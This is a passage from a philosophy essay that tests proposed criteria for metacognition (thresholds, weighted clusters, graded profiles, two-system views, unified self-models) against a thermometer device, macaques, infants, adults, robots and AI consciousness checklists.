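A combination of this kind can still exclude more devices without losing any creatures. For example, a box might judge only temperatures and withhold doubtful answers, while a gauge displays its margin of error for both temperatures and sounds but does nothing with it. The box lacks transfer and the gauge lacks control, so requiring both properties excludes both devices. But an engineer can then connect the gauge to the box's lamp and meet both conditions, since conditions that are easy to meet separately are usually not much harder to meet together.

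Requiring a system to meet at least one of several criteria has the opposite effect, because adding a criterion can admit systems but never exclude any. The device therefore qualifies if it meets any criterion on the list. This approach would work only if every criterion excluded simple devices and each creature met at least one. Only the requirement of mental-state concepts reliably excludes the device, so that requirement would be the only criterion left.

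The remaining form is a cluster with a threshold, where a system qualifies if it meets at least *k* of *n* criteria, and no single criterion is necessary unless *k* equals *n*. With five criteria, a threshold of 5 means meeting all of them, and a threshold of 1 means meeting any one. If the threshold is 3, two systems can qualify with only one criterion in common. This flexibility is attractive because an infant who does badly on one criterion can still qualify by meeting others, while a device that does well on one or two might still fall short.

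### Scoring four cases

The table below applies this idea to five criteria. "Lean representation" means representing some property of one's own processing without needing a concept of mind. The device is the version that measures its own sensors, takes a second reading when that is worthwhile, and judges sounds as well as temperatures. The infant is one of the 20-month-olds who could ask a parent for help. The last column concerns only the process that slows the adult down. A 1 means the case meets the criterion, a 0 means it doesn't, and a ½ means this is in serious doubt.

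| Criterion | Extended device | Macaque | Infant | Adult slowing after an unnoticed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Lean representation | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Transfer | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Mental-state concepts | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3½ | 3½ | 2½ |

All of these scores are debatable. The macaque gets half a point for lean representation because it may be responding to risk without representing its own memory. The infant gets half a point for transfer because the experiment used a single task, and half for concepts because psychologists disagree about whether infants have them. The adult's slowing might come from competition between two responses rather than from an estimate of her own performance.

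On these scores, a threshold low enough to admit the infant also admits the device. A threshold of 4 admits only the device. Admitting the adult requires lowering the threshold to 2½, which admits everything in the table.

Changing the weights doesn't help much. Suppose each criterion has a weight of zero or more, and a system's total is the weighted sum of its scores. The device scores at least as high as the macaque on every criterion, so its total is at least as high whatever the weights are. For the same reason, the adult's total is always at least as high as the device's. The infant could overtake the device, because it has half a point for concepts and the device has none. If concepts have a weight of *w* and the other weights are all 1, the infant's total is 3 + ½*w* and the device's is 4, so the infant comes out ahead when *w* is more than 2. But a threshold between them would then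 exclude the macaque.

A defender of the cluster therefore has to dispute the scores or add a criterion. She could resolve every doubt in favour of the living cases and give the device 0 for lean representation because its figures mean something only to its designer. The macaque and the adult would then have 4 points, the infant 5 and the device 3, so a threshold of 4 would separate the living cases from the device. However, Yamato and colleagues' evolved network got its function from selection, so it can't be denied a representation for that reason. It scores 3 because it has done only one task. A similar network evolved on several tasks would score 4 and pass.

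She might do better with a sixth criterion based on Michel and Lau's reply about consciousness, that the monitoring must inform a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions. The macaque and the infant would plausibly get a point and the device would not, which gives them 4½ and the device 4. This is probably the best case for combining criteria. A system can have beliefs and make decisions without monitoring itself, and even a simple device can monitor itself, but macaques plausibly combine the two and the device doesn't. The new criterion has the same problems as Michel and Lau's reply, though, since it leaves out the adult's slowing and doesn't settle how simple a system with beliefs can be.

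The rows also overlap. A system can't use a representation of its own processing to control what it does without having an internal signal, so the device gets up to three points for what may be one property. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) addresses a similar problem in theories of consciousness. It tests monitoring, the availability of information and the integration of information separately in artificial agents to find out whether they are redundant or complementary. Anyone who adds up criteria for metacognition needs to check first whether they are redundant.

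### One state in every role

An engineer can meet a list of criteria by combining separate parts that don't interact. A box might display an accurate margin of error on a gauge, decide when to light its lamp by a fixed rule that ignores the gauge, and print "I am uncertain" every ten minutes. It would have an internal signal, some control over its answers and a verbal report of uncertainty, but none of these would depend on the others.

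One way to exclude such a box is to require a single state to play all the roles. This is stronger than requiring that every role be filled while allowing different states to fill different roles. The box with the printer satisfies only the weaker requirement.

The extended device can satisfy the stronger claim for every criterion except mental-state concepts by storing, after each judgement, the probability that its answer is right. This number depends on the scatter of its own sensors, determines whether it answers or takes another reading, and means the same for sounds as for temperatures. Using one number for all these purposes is also simpler than maintaining a separate number for each, so the requirement makes the device easier to build.

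A critic could object that only the error variances are about the device itself, so the state that represents its processing isn't the state that decides the answer. But the same might be true of a macaque that declines a test because it judges the test to be risky. Requiring only that each state depend causally on the one before would include the macaque, but it would also include the device, since its variances determine the probability and the probability determines the answer.

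People may have more trouble meeting the requirement than the device does. Nicholson and colleagues' near-zero correlations suggest that the state guiding a bet isn't always the state a person reports, though the measures were noisy. Evidence from magnetic stimulation also suggests this. If so, a woman who declines a question and then explains that she was unsure may be using two states, one to decline and the other to explain. That shouldn't disqualify her from having metacognition.

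### Features that go together for a reason

Another way to improve on a list is to ask why its features occur together. Gold's colour, density and melting point occur together because of its atomic structure, so a chemist who finds some of these properties in a sample has reason to expect the others. Philosophers call a category like this a natural kind. The features of a bolted-together box occur together only because someone put them in the same case.

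Birch proposes this kind of approach for consciousness in animals. He starts from what he calls the facilitation hypothesis, which holds that consciously perceiving something makes it easier to exercise a group of mental abilities in relation to it. He rejects a checklist of separate markers because he is looking for abilities that appear and disappear together.

He has three candidates. The first is learning that one event follows another after a gap. People who hear a tone and then feel a puff of air in the eye a second later learn to blink at the right moment only if they are aware of the connection. When the tone and the puff overlap, people can learn even if a distracting task stops them noticing the connection. The second is quickly learning that a rule has reversed. In one experiment, arrows predicted where a target would appear, and the prediction was later reversed. People adjusted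 within 100 trials only when they consciously saw the arrows. The third is learning connections between different senses, but the evidence for this is mixed.

To apply this to another species, researchers would first look for the abilities and then try to switch them off. They could use masking, for example, in which a second image prevents people from consciously seeing the first. According to Birch, if a procedure removed all three abilities in bees but left simpler kinds of learning intact, this would support the conclusions that the abilities involve consciousness in bees and that the procedure blocks their conscious perception. The evidence would be stronger if the abilities had also tended to evolve together. Birch thinks the case for bees is promising but incomplete. Bees learn reversals quickly and prefer visual patterns that match a rewarded pattern of scent, but he knows of no evidence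 about whether masking affects these abilities.

The method applies readily to metacognition. Researchers would need to impair self-evaluation while leaving ordinary performance intact, and disrupting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex seems to do this in macaques. They could then test whether the same disruption stops a macaque from asking for hints, declining tests and betting sensibly on unfamiliar tasks. If all three got worse together while the animal's memory stayed the same, that would suggest that they depend on a single capacity.

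The human evidence so far is less encouraging. Nicholson and colleagues' emotion-reading task is the kind of interference Birch recommends. It made people's confidence reports worse but not their bets, which separated two abilities that should go together if they belong to one cluster. Some patients are also bad at judging their perception but not their memory. These findings might mean there are several smaller clusters, perhaps one for procedural metacognition and another for analytic metacognition. The behaviour of macaques and infants, and the adult's slowing, could then all belong to the first.

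However, the device would pass this test better than people do. If a fault fixes its stored probability at 1, it answers every question, never takes a second reading, and makes the same mistakes with sounds as with temperatures, though its sensors work as well as before. When an engineer repairs the fault, all of the abilities return. They are lost and restored together because they depend on the same number.

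Someone could reply that a natural kind has to show up across many systems, as Birch suggests when he asks whether abilities evolve together. Engineers can build a box with any selection of features, so the fact that it takes second readings is no evidence that it can judge sounds. But in animals, finding two abilities might be good evidence of a third. The same score can therefore be better evidence in the macaque's case than in the device's, and the scoring table can't show this.

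Birch compares the abilities in his cluster to the symptoms of a disease, which are evidence of the disease but not sufficient for it. A doctor who sees a rash and a fever can suspect measles because measles is an infection that causes them. If metacognition is similarly a further condition that causes animals to opt out and seek hints, a cluster can help researchers find it, but they would still have to say what the condition is. A description of what it does might also fit a simple device, while a description of the neurons involved would exclude every machine, however sophisticated, which is the sort of exclusion Block called chauvinist. If metacognition just is the abilities, they are not symptoms of anything further, and researchers again have to decide which abilities count.

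The choice of abilities also depends on theory. *Representational markers of consciousness* argues that Birch's hypothesis could produce both false positives and false negatives, depending on the theory. The hypothesis may attribute consciousness where higher-order theories deny it, and miss it where local recurrence theories, which locate consciousness in feedback between nearby brain areas, allow it. The paper proposes looking at internal representations instead of behaviour. For metacognition, this would probably just move the disagreement from abilities to representations. Carruthers and Williams would exclude opting out from the list of abilities, but researchers who examine internal representations can still disagree about whether a given state represents the subject's own mind, as they do about Yamato and colleagues' network.

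### Checklists for conscious machines

A second model comes from research on whether computers could be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) assesses AI systems using several scientific theories of consciousness at once. Two members of the team, Simon and Long (2023), explain the method in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*. The team makes a single list of the properties, or "indicators", that each theory requires, without trying to decide which theory is right. The more indicators a system has, the more confident they become that it is conscious. How much a match should count depends on how similar the system's function is to the one in the theory, how good the evidence for the theory is, and how likely it is that consciousness is a matter of computation.

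A system that has most of the indicators doesn't automatically count as conscious, because the list isn't a definition of consciousness. Simon and Long report that no system they examined in 2023 had all the indicators, but that there was no obvious obstacle to building one that did. A 2025 version keeps the method and, according to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), recommends using the indicators to update one's confidence that an engineered system is conscious.

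One of Simon and Long's examples shows that indicators can be harder to satisfy together than separately. Global workspace theory requires a set of specialised modules and a shared workspace that broadcasts information to them. In a typical language model, the obvious candidate for the workspace is the channel that carries information from each layer to the next. If each module occupies particular layers, the channel doesn't broadcast to all of them. If the modules spread across many layers, nothing separates them from the channel. Each reading satisfies only one part of the theory. Requiring one state or structure to play all the roles is therefore useful here, even though the thermometer device can meet that requirement for most criteria.

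The approach can't simply be borrowed to define metacognition, since metacognition is already on the list. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tests an indicator that requires a system to act on its beliefs and to update them through metacognitive monitoring. It reports evidence of this in language models, without concluding that they are conscious. But whether a model has the indicator depends on what counts as metacognitive monitoring. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* measures it as the probability that a system's confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The thermometer device would score well above chance on this measure.

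Someone could instead make a new checklist from theories of metacognition and assign each theory a credence. A system's probability of being metacognitive would be the sum of the credences of the theories that count it as metacognitive. Suppose we give 0.4 to lean representation, 0.3 to transfer and 0.3 to mental-state concepts. Even if we accept that macaques represent their own processing, a macaque gets 0.7, and so does the device. Other credences would give different numbers, but the device would never score lower than the macaque, for the same reason as before.

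Credences are also harder to interpret for metacognition than for consciousness. Theories of consciousness are mostly rival accounts of the same phenomenon, so it makes sense to be 30 per cent confident in one of them. But some of the disagreement about metacognition is about how to use the word. Flavell could agree with Nelson and Narens about every experiment and still apply the term differently, and it's not clear what 30 per cent confidence in Flavell's usage would mean. A credence makes better sense if metacognition has to be a form of self-awareness, because there may be a fact about which systems are self-aware.

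The approach suits metacognition better than consciousness in one respect. It assumes that the right computation is enough, whatever carries it out. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* questions this assumption when discussing the 2025 version, comparing it with the view that consciousness depends on biology. The assumption is less controversial for monitoring and control, which many people would readily attribute to a machine. But it becomes controversial again for anyone who thinks self-awareness requires consciousness.

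### Arbitrary weights and thresholds

The most common complaint about scores is that their weights and thresholds are arbitrary, since it is unclear why three criteria out of five should be enough or why transfer should count as much as control. An arbitrary threshold does no harm if the scores put the cases in the right order. No exact number of hairs makes someone bald, but some people are clearly balder than others, and we can draw a line somewhere. The table, however, wrongly ranks the device first, and neither a different threshold nor a continuous score would change that.

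Weights are a bigger problem because they can affect the order. One answer is to choose them using cases everyone agrees on. Negro and Mudrik, in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, describe a test for patients with brain injuries in which doctors send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the response is. The idea came from integrated information theory, but people who reject that theory can still trust the test because it predicts which patients will recover consciousness. Negro and Mudrik favour combining several such tests, weighting each as evidence, and revising the method as results come in.

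Metacognition has agreed cases too. An adult who correctly says that she isn't sure has metacognition if anyone does, and the thermometer device is the standard example of something that lacks the kind that matters. But the adult would score 1 on every row of the table, and the device scores 1 on every row except mental-state concepts, so the agreed cases give us no reason to put weight on any other row. Choosing the weights to fit these cases therefore leads to the strict criterion of Perner and Carruthers, which excludes the macaque. To get a different result, we would have to count the macaque as an agreed case of metacognition, which it isn't.

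Another answer is to make the assumptions explicit and see how much they affect the result. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, arrange theories of consciousness by the level at which they describe a system, from its outward behaviour to its relationship with its environment. They then combine the evidence at each level with the probability that the level is the one that matters. Their model gives sensible results for a human and a thermostat. For current language models, the probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending as much on which level the user thinks is important as on how they read the evidence. They present these figures to illustrate how sensitive the result is to assumptions, not as an estimate.

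This kind of transparency is useful, but it doesn't settle which weights to use. Checking a model against a human and a thermostat is also an easier test than the ones a criterion for metacognition has to pass. An ordinary thermostat doesn't estimate its own uncertainty, so a model could give the right result for it and still rank the extended thermometer device above an infant.

Thresholds are easier to justify when they are for making decisions. The device's own threshold of 0.8 follows from the points it wins and loses. Similarly, suppose a committee has to decide whether experimenters must let a species decline difficult trials, and believes with probability *p* that the species can tell when it is unsure. If wrongly granting the option costs *F* and wrongly refusing it costs *M*, the expected costs are (1 − *p*)*F* and *pM*, so the committee should grant the option when:

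- *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If wrongly refusing is four times as bad as wrongly accepting, the threshold is 0.2. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) similarly uses thresholds and gradations to link indicators of consciousness to obligations to protect AI systems. But a threshold only settles when to treat something as metacognitive. The committee still needs a way to estimate *p*, and it needs to know what *p* is the probability of.

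Another option is to use no weights. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) recommend comparing artificial systems by a profile of their abilities along several dimensions, without asking which is more aware overall. They define awareness as the ability to process, store and use information in pursuit of goals, so they can accept that a simple machine has some of it. For metacognition, this would mean keeping every row of the table except the last. Researchers could then describe precisely how a macaque differs from an infant, but the macaque's profile would differ from the device's only in the disputed half point for lean representation.

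## Treating metacognition as a matter of degree

A profile describes what a system can do without settling whether the system is metacognitive, and perhaps nobody needs to settle that. The dilemma is that each criterion draws the line in the wrong place, which assumes that there is a line. If metacognition comes in degrees, the device might have a little of it, the macaque might have more, and an adult who says she is unsure might have more still.

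The reply that metacognition comes in degrees can mean three different things. Metacognition might be a single quantity, so that any two systems have either equal amounts or one has more. It might be several quantities with no natural way to combine them into one score. Or the word might cover two or more distinct things, as "jade" covers two different minerals. In that case, a macaque and an adult human may have different kinds of metacognition, and it makes no sense to ask how far one has progressed toward the other.

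Even if no sharp line separates having metacognition from lacking it, the device doesn't necessarily have any. No exact number of grains makes a heap, but a single grain isn't a tiny heap, whereas a drop of water is a tiny amount of water. If metacognition is like a heap, the device can have none, but we still need an explanation of why the macaque is closer to having it. If metacognition is like water, the device has some, and part of the triviality objection stands.

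### A single scale

A single scale of metacognition could measure how well a system's confidence tracks its accuracy. *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) recommends measures that separate the capacity for introspection from response biases and from skill at the task. One such measure is the efficiency score that Servajean and Servajean used for language models. The thermometer device calculates its confidence from the same figures that determine its answer and uses all the information in them, so it should score about 1, higher than any of those models.

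The score is a useful measure of how much information a system's confidence preserves, but as a scale of metacognition it puts the device above GPT-5 and would put it well above any person whose confidence is a poor guide to her accuracy. A defender of the single scale could instead measure how sophisticated the monitoring is, but sophistication involves several things that needn't increase together.

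Studies of patients are also evidence against treating metacognition as a single quantity. Fleming and colleagues describe work on people with Alzheimer's disease, brain injury or schizophrenia in which insight into one aspect of an illness did not necessarily predict insight into another, so a single score for each patient would hide these differences.

### A map with three axes

Fleming and colleagues propose mapping the field along three axes. The first is the order of the behaviour. Second-order behaviour is a decision that depends on another of the subject's own responses, past or future, such as a bet on an answer already given. The second is the level of the representation behind the behaviour, which may concern the object of the task or the subject's own processing. The third is what Block calls access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control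 of action.

They use the map to locate theories and measures, not devices and animals, so the positions in this table are open to dispute.

| Case | Behaviour | Representation | Access consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device that passes on hard cases | First-order | Disputed | None, if access needs a subject |
| Device that answers, then bets | Second-order | Disputed | None, if access needs a subject |
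| Macaque that answers, then bets | Second-order | Disputed | Unclear |
| Adult slowing after an unnoticed error | Second-order | Disputed | No |
| Adult who says that she is unsure | Second-order | About her own state | Yes |

The two rows for the device show that the order of a behaviour reveals little about the system that produces it. Suppose the designer makes the box answer every question and then decide whether to stake points on its answer. It uses the same 75 per cent, calculated in the same way, but its behaviour is now second-order because the rules of the task have changed. Hampton's macaques are harder to place because they decided whether to take a test before it appeared, and a decision about a future response arguably counts as second-order.

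Most of the disagreement between Carruthers and his opponents concerns the second axis. Fleming and colleagues think experiments should establish, case by case, whether second-order behaviour requires a representation of the subject's own processing. It doesn't in some models, because the strength of the evidence guides both the choice and the confidence. Brain damage that impairs people's confidence but not their performance suggests that confidence is represented at least partly separately. But, as Fleming and colleagues point out, a separate representation need not represent the original one.

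The map also doesn't rank one case above another. An adult who names an object in plain view has access consciousness without second-order behaviour, while one who slows down after an unnoticed error has the reverse. Fleming and colleagues say it is still an empirical question how independent the axes are, so access consciousness and second-order behaviour might occur together more often than these examples suggest.

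### Mapping possible introspective systems

Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, propose a broader map of possible introspective systems. On their definition, a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its present behaviour. It needn't represent those states as mental. They keep the definition broad because they worry that a richer one would build in assumptions from the human case.

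They imagine an engineer who starts with a simple mind that has perceptions, beliefs and desires, and gives it an introspective device. The engineer has to decide how directly the device responds to the states it represents. A mercury thermometer responds to temperature directly, whereas a weather app displays it only after a long chain of causes. She also has to decide whether the device produces something more like a sensation or more like a belief, and how much the rest of the mind can change the way it works.

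The engineer then has to choose which states the device distinguishes and how it characterises them. For example, the controller, one of Kammerer and Frankish's imaginary creatures, is aware of its own states only as abilities. A person might be aware of believing that her PIN is 3336, but a controller would be aware only that it can withdraw money. Finally, she can install one device or several, and coordinate them or let them compete.

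Most of these choices don't make a mind more or less introspective, and human introspection isn't the upper limit. For instance, people can't tell by introspection when they formed a belief, whereas a computer easily records when its files changed.

The thermometer device would fall outside the map because it has no beliefs or desires to represent, even though its stored variances might be as good an introspective mechanism as some minds have. As in several earlier proposals, the device is excluded because it lacks a surrounding mind. When Comșa and Shanahan adapted the definition to language models, they replaced "mental states" with the more neutral "internal states", which puts the device on the map.

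Kammerer and Frankish also assume that introspective information is available throughout the system and typically produces either beliefs about one's own mind or feelings that can lead to such beliefs. Their definition, though intended to be liberal, therefore excludes one of the cases on the dilemma's list, an adult who slows down after an error she hasn't noticed.

Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, objects that the definition is too liberal to pick out anything worth studying. He invents "bistrospection", in which a system represents local restaurants in a way that can guide its behaviour. Aliens who mistake a restaurant for a rival group's fuel store are bistrospecting, and so is someone who looks up restaurants on a phone, but studying the aliens would reveal nothing about the person with the phone. Stoljar compares the programme to a science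 of Tuesdays, a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

Stoljar suggests two restrictions. Introspection must represent conscious mental states, and it must do so by a process distinct from the perception and inference people use to learn about others' conscious states. These restrictions exclude the device, but also the adult's unnoticed error. Macaques qualify only if they have conscious states and a special way of representing them. If Carruthers is right that people know their own minds with the faculty they use to understand others, people may not qualify either. Stoljar accepts that whether any creature qualifies is a substantive question.

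His objection may be a little unfair, because Kammerer and Frankish don't expect all forms of introspection to resemble one another. They want to find the forms that work efficiently, and what works for one system might work for others. For example, they report that machines exposed to attack may benefit from several independent monitors of the same process. That could be true of very different machines, but it would be equally true of monitors that nobody would call introspective, so classing a wide range of systems as introspective does little to explain the benefit.

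Other responses concern method. *Studying Introspection in Animals and AIs* (2023) finds Kammerer and Frankish's discussion of non-humans brief and offers guidance on how to study them. Kammerer and Frankish think that finding introspection in distant relatives of ours, such as octopuses, would be especially informative, because they would be less likely to have inherited it from a common ancestor. *Can We Use the Study of Introspection to Assess Decision-Making* (2023) replies that researchers can judge what goes on inside such animals only from their behaviour. Since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, it might be hard to say where on the map an octopus belongs.

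### Profiles of awareness

Meertens and colleagues come closer to a practical method. For artificial systems that act in the physical world, they suggest five provisional dimensions: awareness of space, of time, of the system's own physical state, of its own processing, and of the actions open to it. Researchers would identify the relevant abilities on each dimension and test them with a set of tasks suited to the system. The system would have to show each ability reliably as conditions change, not just once.

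Their examples of metacognitive awareness include assessing one's confidence, seeking more information and opting out, and the extended thermometer device does all three. Their category of self-awareness, which they limit to a system's physical states, includes detecting faults. The device that detected greater scatter after a wire worked loose does this at least crudely.

Meertens and colleagues deny that a thermostat is aware, because it can't adapt its response, generalise to new conditions or combine temperature with other information. But the extended device combines two thermometers, adjusts when there is a fault and judges sounds as well as temperatures. It would probably score modestly on both metacognitive awareness and self-awareness.

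This result is much less embarrassing than the triviality objection, because Meertens and colleagues mean so little by self-awareness. They use the word "awareness" to avoid claims about consciousness, and they describe information processing without assuming a unified subject who has the information. A warehouse robot that detects a damaged wheel is self-aware in their sense. Someone impressed by Natua's use of the third lever presumably had a richer kind of self-awareness in mind.

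### Whether a little metacognition brings a little self-awareness

If metacognition comes in degrees, the argument behind the triviality objection becomes that the device has a little metacognition, a little metacognition brings a little self-awareness, and so the device has a little self-awareness. A defender of degrees might accept this conclusion as harmless, but it is no more believable than the original one, which people found absurd even though it was already only that the device is minimally self-aware.

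The defender could instead deny that self-awareness increases with metacognition. If the device records 10,000 readings instead of 100, it estimates its own reliability much more accurately. Its confidence becomes a better guide to its accuracy, but it would be strange to conclude that it has become more self-aware.

People can also have one without the other. Fleming and colleagues report an argument by the philosopher David Rosenthal about having a name on the tip of one's tongue. Someone in this state has a metacognitive feeling about a memory, but the feeling doesn't make her aware of the memory. The example shows that a metacognitive state can leave its subject unaware of the state it concerns. It doesn't show that the feeling involves no self-awareness, because she may still be aware that she seems to know the name. The patients with schizophrenia who judged their performance normally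 but their agency abnormally are another reason for doubt.

If the defender denies the link between metacognition and self-awareness, it is not absurd to say that the device has some metacognition. This answers the triviality objection, but the answer doesn't depend on treating metacognition as a matter of degree, since a theorist who thinks metacognition is all-or-nothing can deny the link just as easily.

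### Two systems

Carruthers thinks controlling a mental process and representing it are not degrees of one thing. He calls the first executive and the second metarepresentational, and urges psychologists to stop using "metacognition" for either.

He also explains why the two can look like stages of one ability. In people, the contents of working memory, which holds information for current use, reach many other brain systems. These include the mindreading system, which may label a memory as a memory. People's executive control therefore often comes with thoughts about their own minds, so a monkey's control can easily look like a weaker version of the same thing. On his view, these thoughts usually accompany the control but are not needed for it.

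Shea and colleagues also distinguish two systems, but they count both as metacognition. They borrow a common distinction between fast, automatic processes, many of which can run at once, and slower processes that handle one problem at a time and depend on a limited working memory. System 1 metacognition uses signals such as the variance of a percept to control processes within one individual. System 2 metacognition, which they think is probably unique to humans, makes such signals available for report, uses them to work out what to do next, and constructs new estimates from several weak cues.

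They propose that system 2 metacognition is for coordinating processes in different people. For example, a hunter can tell his companion that he has only a poor view of a rabbit, and an expert can teach a novice what to do when memory fails. More boldly, they suggest that system 2 metacognition evolved for this purpose, and that people's conscious control of their own thinking came later as a side effect.

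This is a difference of kind because improving system 1 doesn't bring it closer to system 2. A brain could weight sight and touch perfectly without being able to report anything about either. People can also be very wrong about the information they use to catch a ball and still usefully tell each other how confident they are.

Sharing confidence can improve joint judgements, but not always. As Fleming and colleagues describe, Bahrami and colleagues found that working together harmed performance when one member of a pair was much more sensitive than the other. The harm was smaller when people marked their confidence on a visual scale instead of talking.

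In a model of these experiments, each person communicates how many standard deviations her estimate is from the dividing line. Suppose the pair goes by the sum of these two numbers, the room is at 21 degrees, and both people are judging whether it is warmer than 20:

- If both have a typical error of 1 degree, each is right 84 per cent of the time alone, and together they are right 92 per cent of the time.
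- If one has a typical error of 4 degrees, the sum averages 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 with a standard deviation of √2, so together they are right only 81 per cent of the time, and the better observer should have ignored the other.

Two thermometer devices with errors of 1 and 4 degrees could send each other their readings and variances, weight the readings accordingly, and be right 85 per cent of the time. So a pair of simple devices can perform the coordinating function well, in this case better than people who share a single number. But the devices lack general working memory and the ability to work out what a signal means.

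Shea and colleagues suggest a way to test animals for that ability. An experimenter trains an animal to seek a reward after decisions that are probably right, then reverses the rule so that seeking a reward works only after decisions that are probably wrong. The animal should have trouble if a signal of high confidence merely triggers the search for a reward, but it should adapt if it can learn what the signal means. The test seems better at detecting the lack of a second system than its presence, because a box that counts how often its bets succeed at high and low probabilities would also adapt before long.

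The division explains well how a macaque might differ from an adult who discusses her doubts. But resolving the dilemma also requires distinguishing the macaque from the device, and both seem to have system 1 metacognition if the device has any cognition at all. Counting only system 2 as real metacognition would exclude the macaque along with the device.

### Comparing systems and predicting what they do

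Without weights, one profile clearly ranks above another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Clear rankings become rare as dimensions are added. If two systems' scores were independent and never tied, the chance that one would score higher than the other on all *n* dimensions would be 2 × (½)^*n*, which is a half for two dimensions and one in sixteen for five. Real abilities are often correlated, which makes clear rankings more common, but in the earlier table the clear ranking placed the device above the macaque.

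Comparing systems on even one dimension requires a common measure. According to Meertens and colleagues, the easiest comparison is between versions of the same system with different abilities switched on. Comparing very different machines is harder because they need different versions of the same tests, and comparing machines with animals is hardest. Their method is therefore least reliable for comparing the device with the macaque.

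The graded approach does better at prediction. In one reported experiment, researchers varied what a swarm of robots knew while moving goods. The robots knew either a box's exact location or only its quadrant, and could either diagnose a fault or only detect one. The swarm was not most efficient when it had the most information of both kinds. This finding is useful to a designer, but it depends on treating the abilities separately. A designer using a single awareness score would have wrongly expected more awareness to be better.

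The two-system view makes different predictions. If Shea and colleagues are right, preventing people from telling each other how confident they are should harm their performance on an unfamiliar joint task in a way that blocking talk about the task itself does not. Giving them something else to remember should also harm it, but have little effect on automatic self-monitoring. And people with higher general intelligence should do better at such joint tasks. Shea and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their hypothesis is still limited. Carruthers's prediction about autistic people was riskier, and later experiments broadly supported it. If metacognition varies along a single scale, people who are better at opting out should generally be better at judging their own uncertainty, but those experiments found near-zero correlations between the two, although the measures were noisy.

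## Tying metacognition to a unified self-model

Perhaps the thermometer device lacks a subject that could be unsure. It has figures for thermometer A, thermometer B and its latest answer, but nothing in it represents the device as a whole. A woman who is unsure whether she locked her door can think of herself as the same person who is late for work and will have to go back and check. On this view, self-monitoring amounts to self-awareness only when its results feed a unified self-model. Such a model represents the system as a single bearer of its states, and many of the system's processes use it.

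A theorist could use this as a restricted criterion for metacognition, so that monitoring without a unified self-model wouldn't count. Or she could let metacognition be cheap and apply the condition only to the step from metacognition to self-awareness. The second option is easier to defend, because unnoticed corrections can then still count as metacognition. Either way, she has to say what a unified self-model is. From least to most demanding, it could be:

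- a shared store that many monitors write to and many processes read
- a representation of one bearer of past, present and future states
- a first-person representation that guides action as "me"

### A store that many monitors share

In *Précis*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2005) defines a self-model as an integrated model that a system has of itself as a whole. He doesn't think such models are rare. He cites a proof that anything that regulates a complex system must become a model of it, and he grants that "any machine can do self-directed modeling".

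Consider a warehouse robot whose modules count their own mistakes and record the results in one table. The camera misreads 10 per cent of labels and the scanner 2 per cent, while the gripper drops 5 per cent of parcels and the suction cup 10 per cent. The robot has to fetch a product that is in two aisles:

- In the wide aisle, it would use the camera and the gripper, so its chance of success is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent.
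- In the narrow aisle, it would use the scanner and the suction cup, so its chance is 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88 per cent.

The robot chooses the narrow aisle. If dust raises the scanner's error rate to 10 per cent, the chance of success there falls to 81 per cent, and the robot chooses the wide aisle. Another program uses the same table to decide how many orders to accept, and a third requests maintenance when an error rate doubles.

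If a critic objects that the table describes the robot's parts and not the robot, an engineer can add a row for the proportion of orders the whole robot completes and let the other programs use it. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025) describes two designs for humanlike minds, MIDCA and Clarion, that place specialised modules for metacognition on top of the ones that do the ordinary thinking. The robot meets the condition without such modules, so requiring only a shared store is too inclusive.

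Requiring a unified self-model may also be too exclusive. When a typist corrects a slip without noticing, the error signal may stay within the processes that control her fingers, where nothing else in her mind can use it. The evidence on conscious monitoring is less clear. Some patients judge their memory accurately and their perception poorly, but this could happen with a shared store if only one of the monitors that write to it had failed. The correlation between opting out and reporting confidence is near zero, though noisy, and fits a shared store less well.

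Macaques that transferred their betting from perception tasks to memory tasks may have a shared store of information about themselves, or they may use one scale of confidence for separate tasks. An experimenter could test for a shared store by impairing a macaque's memory, for example by keeping it awake, and letting it discover the impairment in a picture test. If it then looked into tubes for food more often, even when it had seen where the food went, it would be using what it had learned about its memory in one task to guide its behaviour in another. The experimenter would have to rule out that tired monkeys look around more.

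### One bearer of past, present and future states

The robot's table has no history, whereas people think of themselves as lasting. Metzinger (2013), in *Why are dreams interesting for philosophers?*, says that a system represents itself as single if it represents itself as one countable individual with an identity. To do this, the system must integrate contents from several sources, none of which already represents the whole. In his earlier paper, Metzinger says that people experience themselves as located in the present, with a past and a future. Representing their current state lets them compare it with their memories and make plans without mistaking the plans for how things are.

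The robot can do something similar if each entry in its table has a date and the robot's number. If unit 7's scanner misread 2 per cent of labels on Monday and 6 per cent on Wednesday, it will misread 10 per cent on Friday at this rate, so unit 7 books a cleaning for Thursday. If the table covers a fleet, the number distinguishes unit 7's history from unit 8's. When an engineer replaces the scanner, the program resets the scanner's row and keeps the others, so it treats unit 7 as the same robot with a new part.

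A defender could say that the number only groups the rows and doesn't represent anything that lasts, but she would then have to say what else is necessary. Perhaps the robot would have to wonder whether it is still the same robot, but that requires concepts that infants lack. Or it might have to care what happens to it on Friday. That requirement would exclude the robot more convincingly, but because it lacks motives, not because of how it monitors itself.

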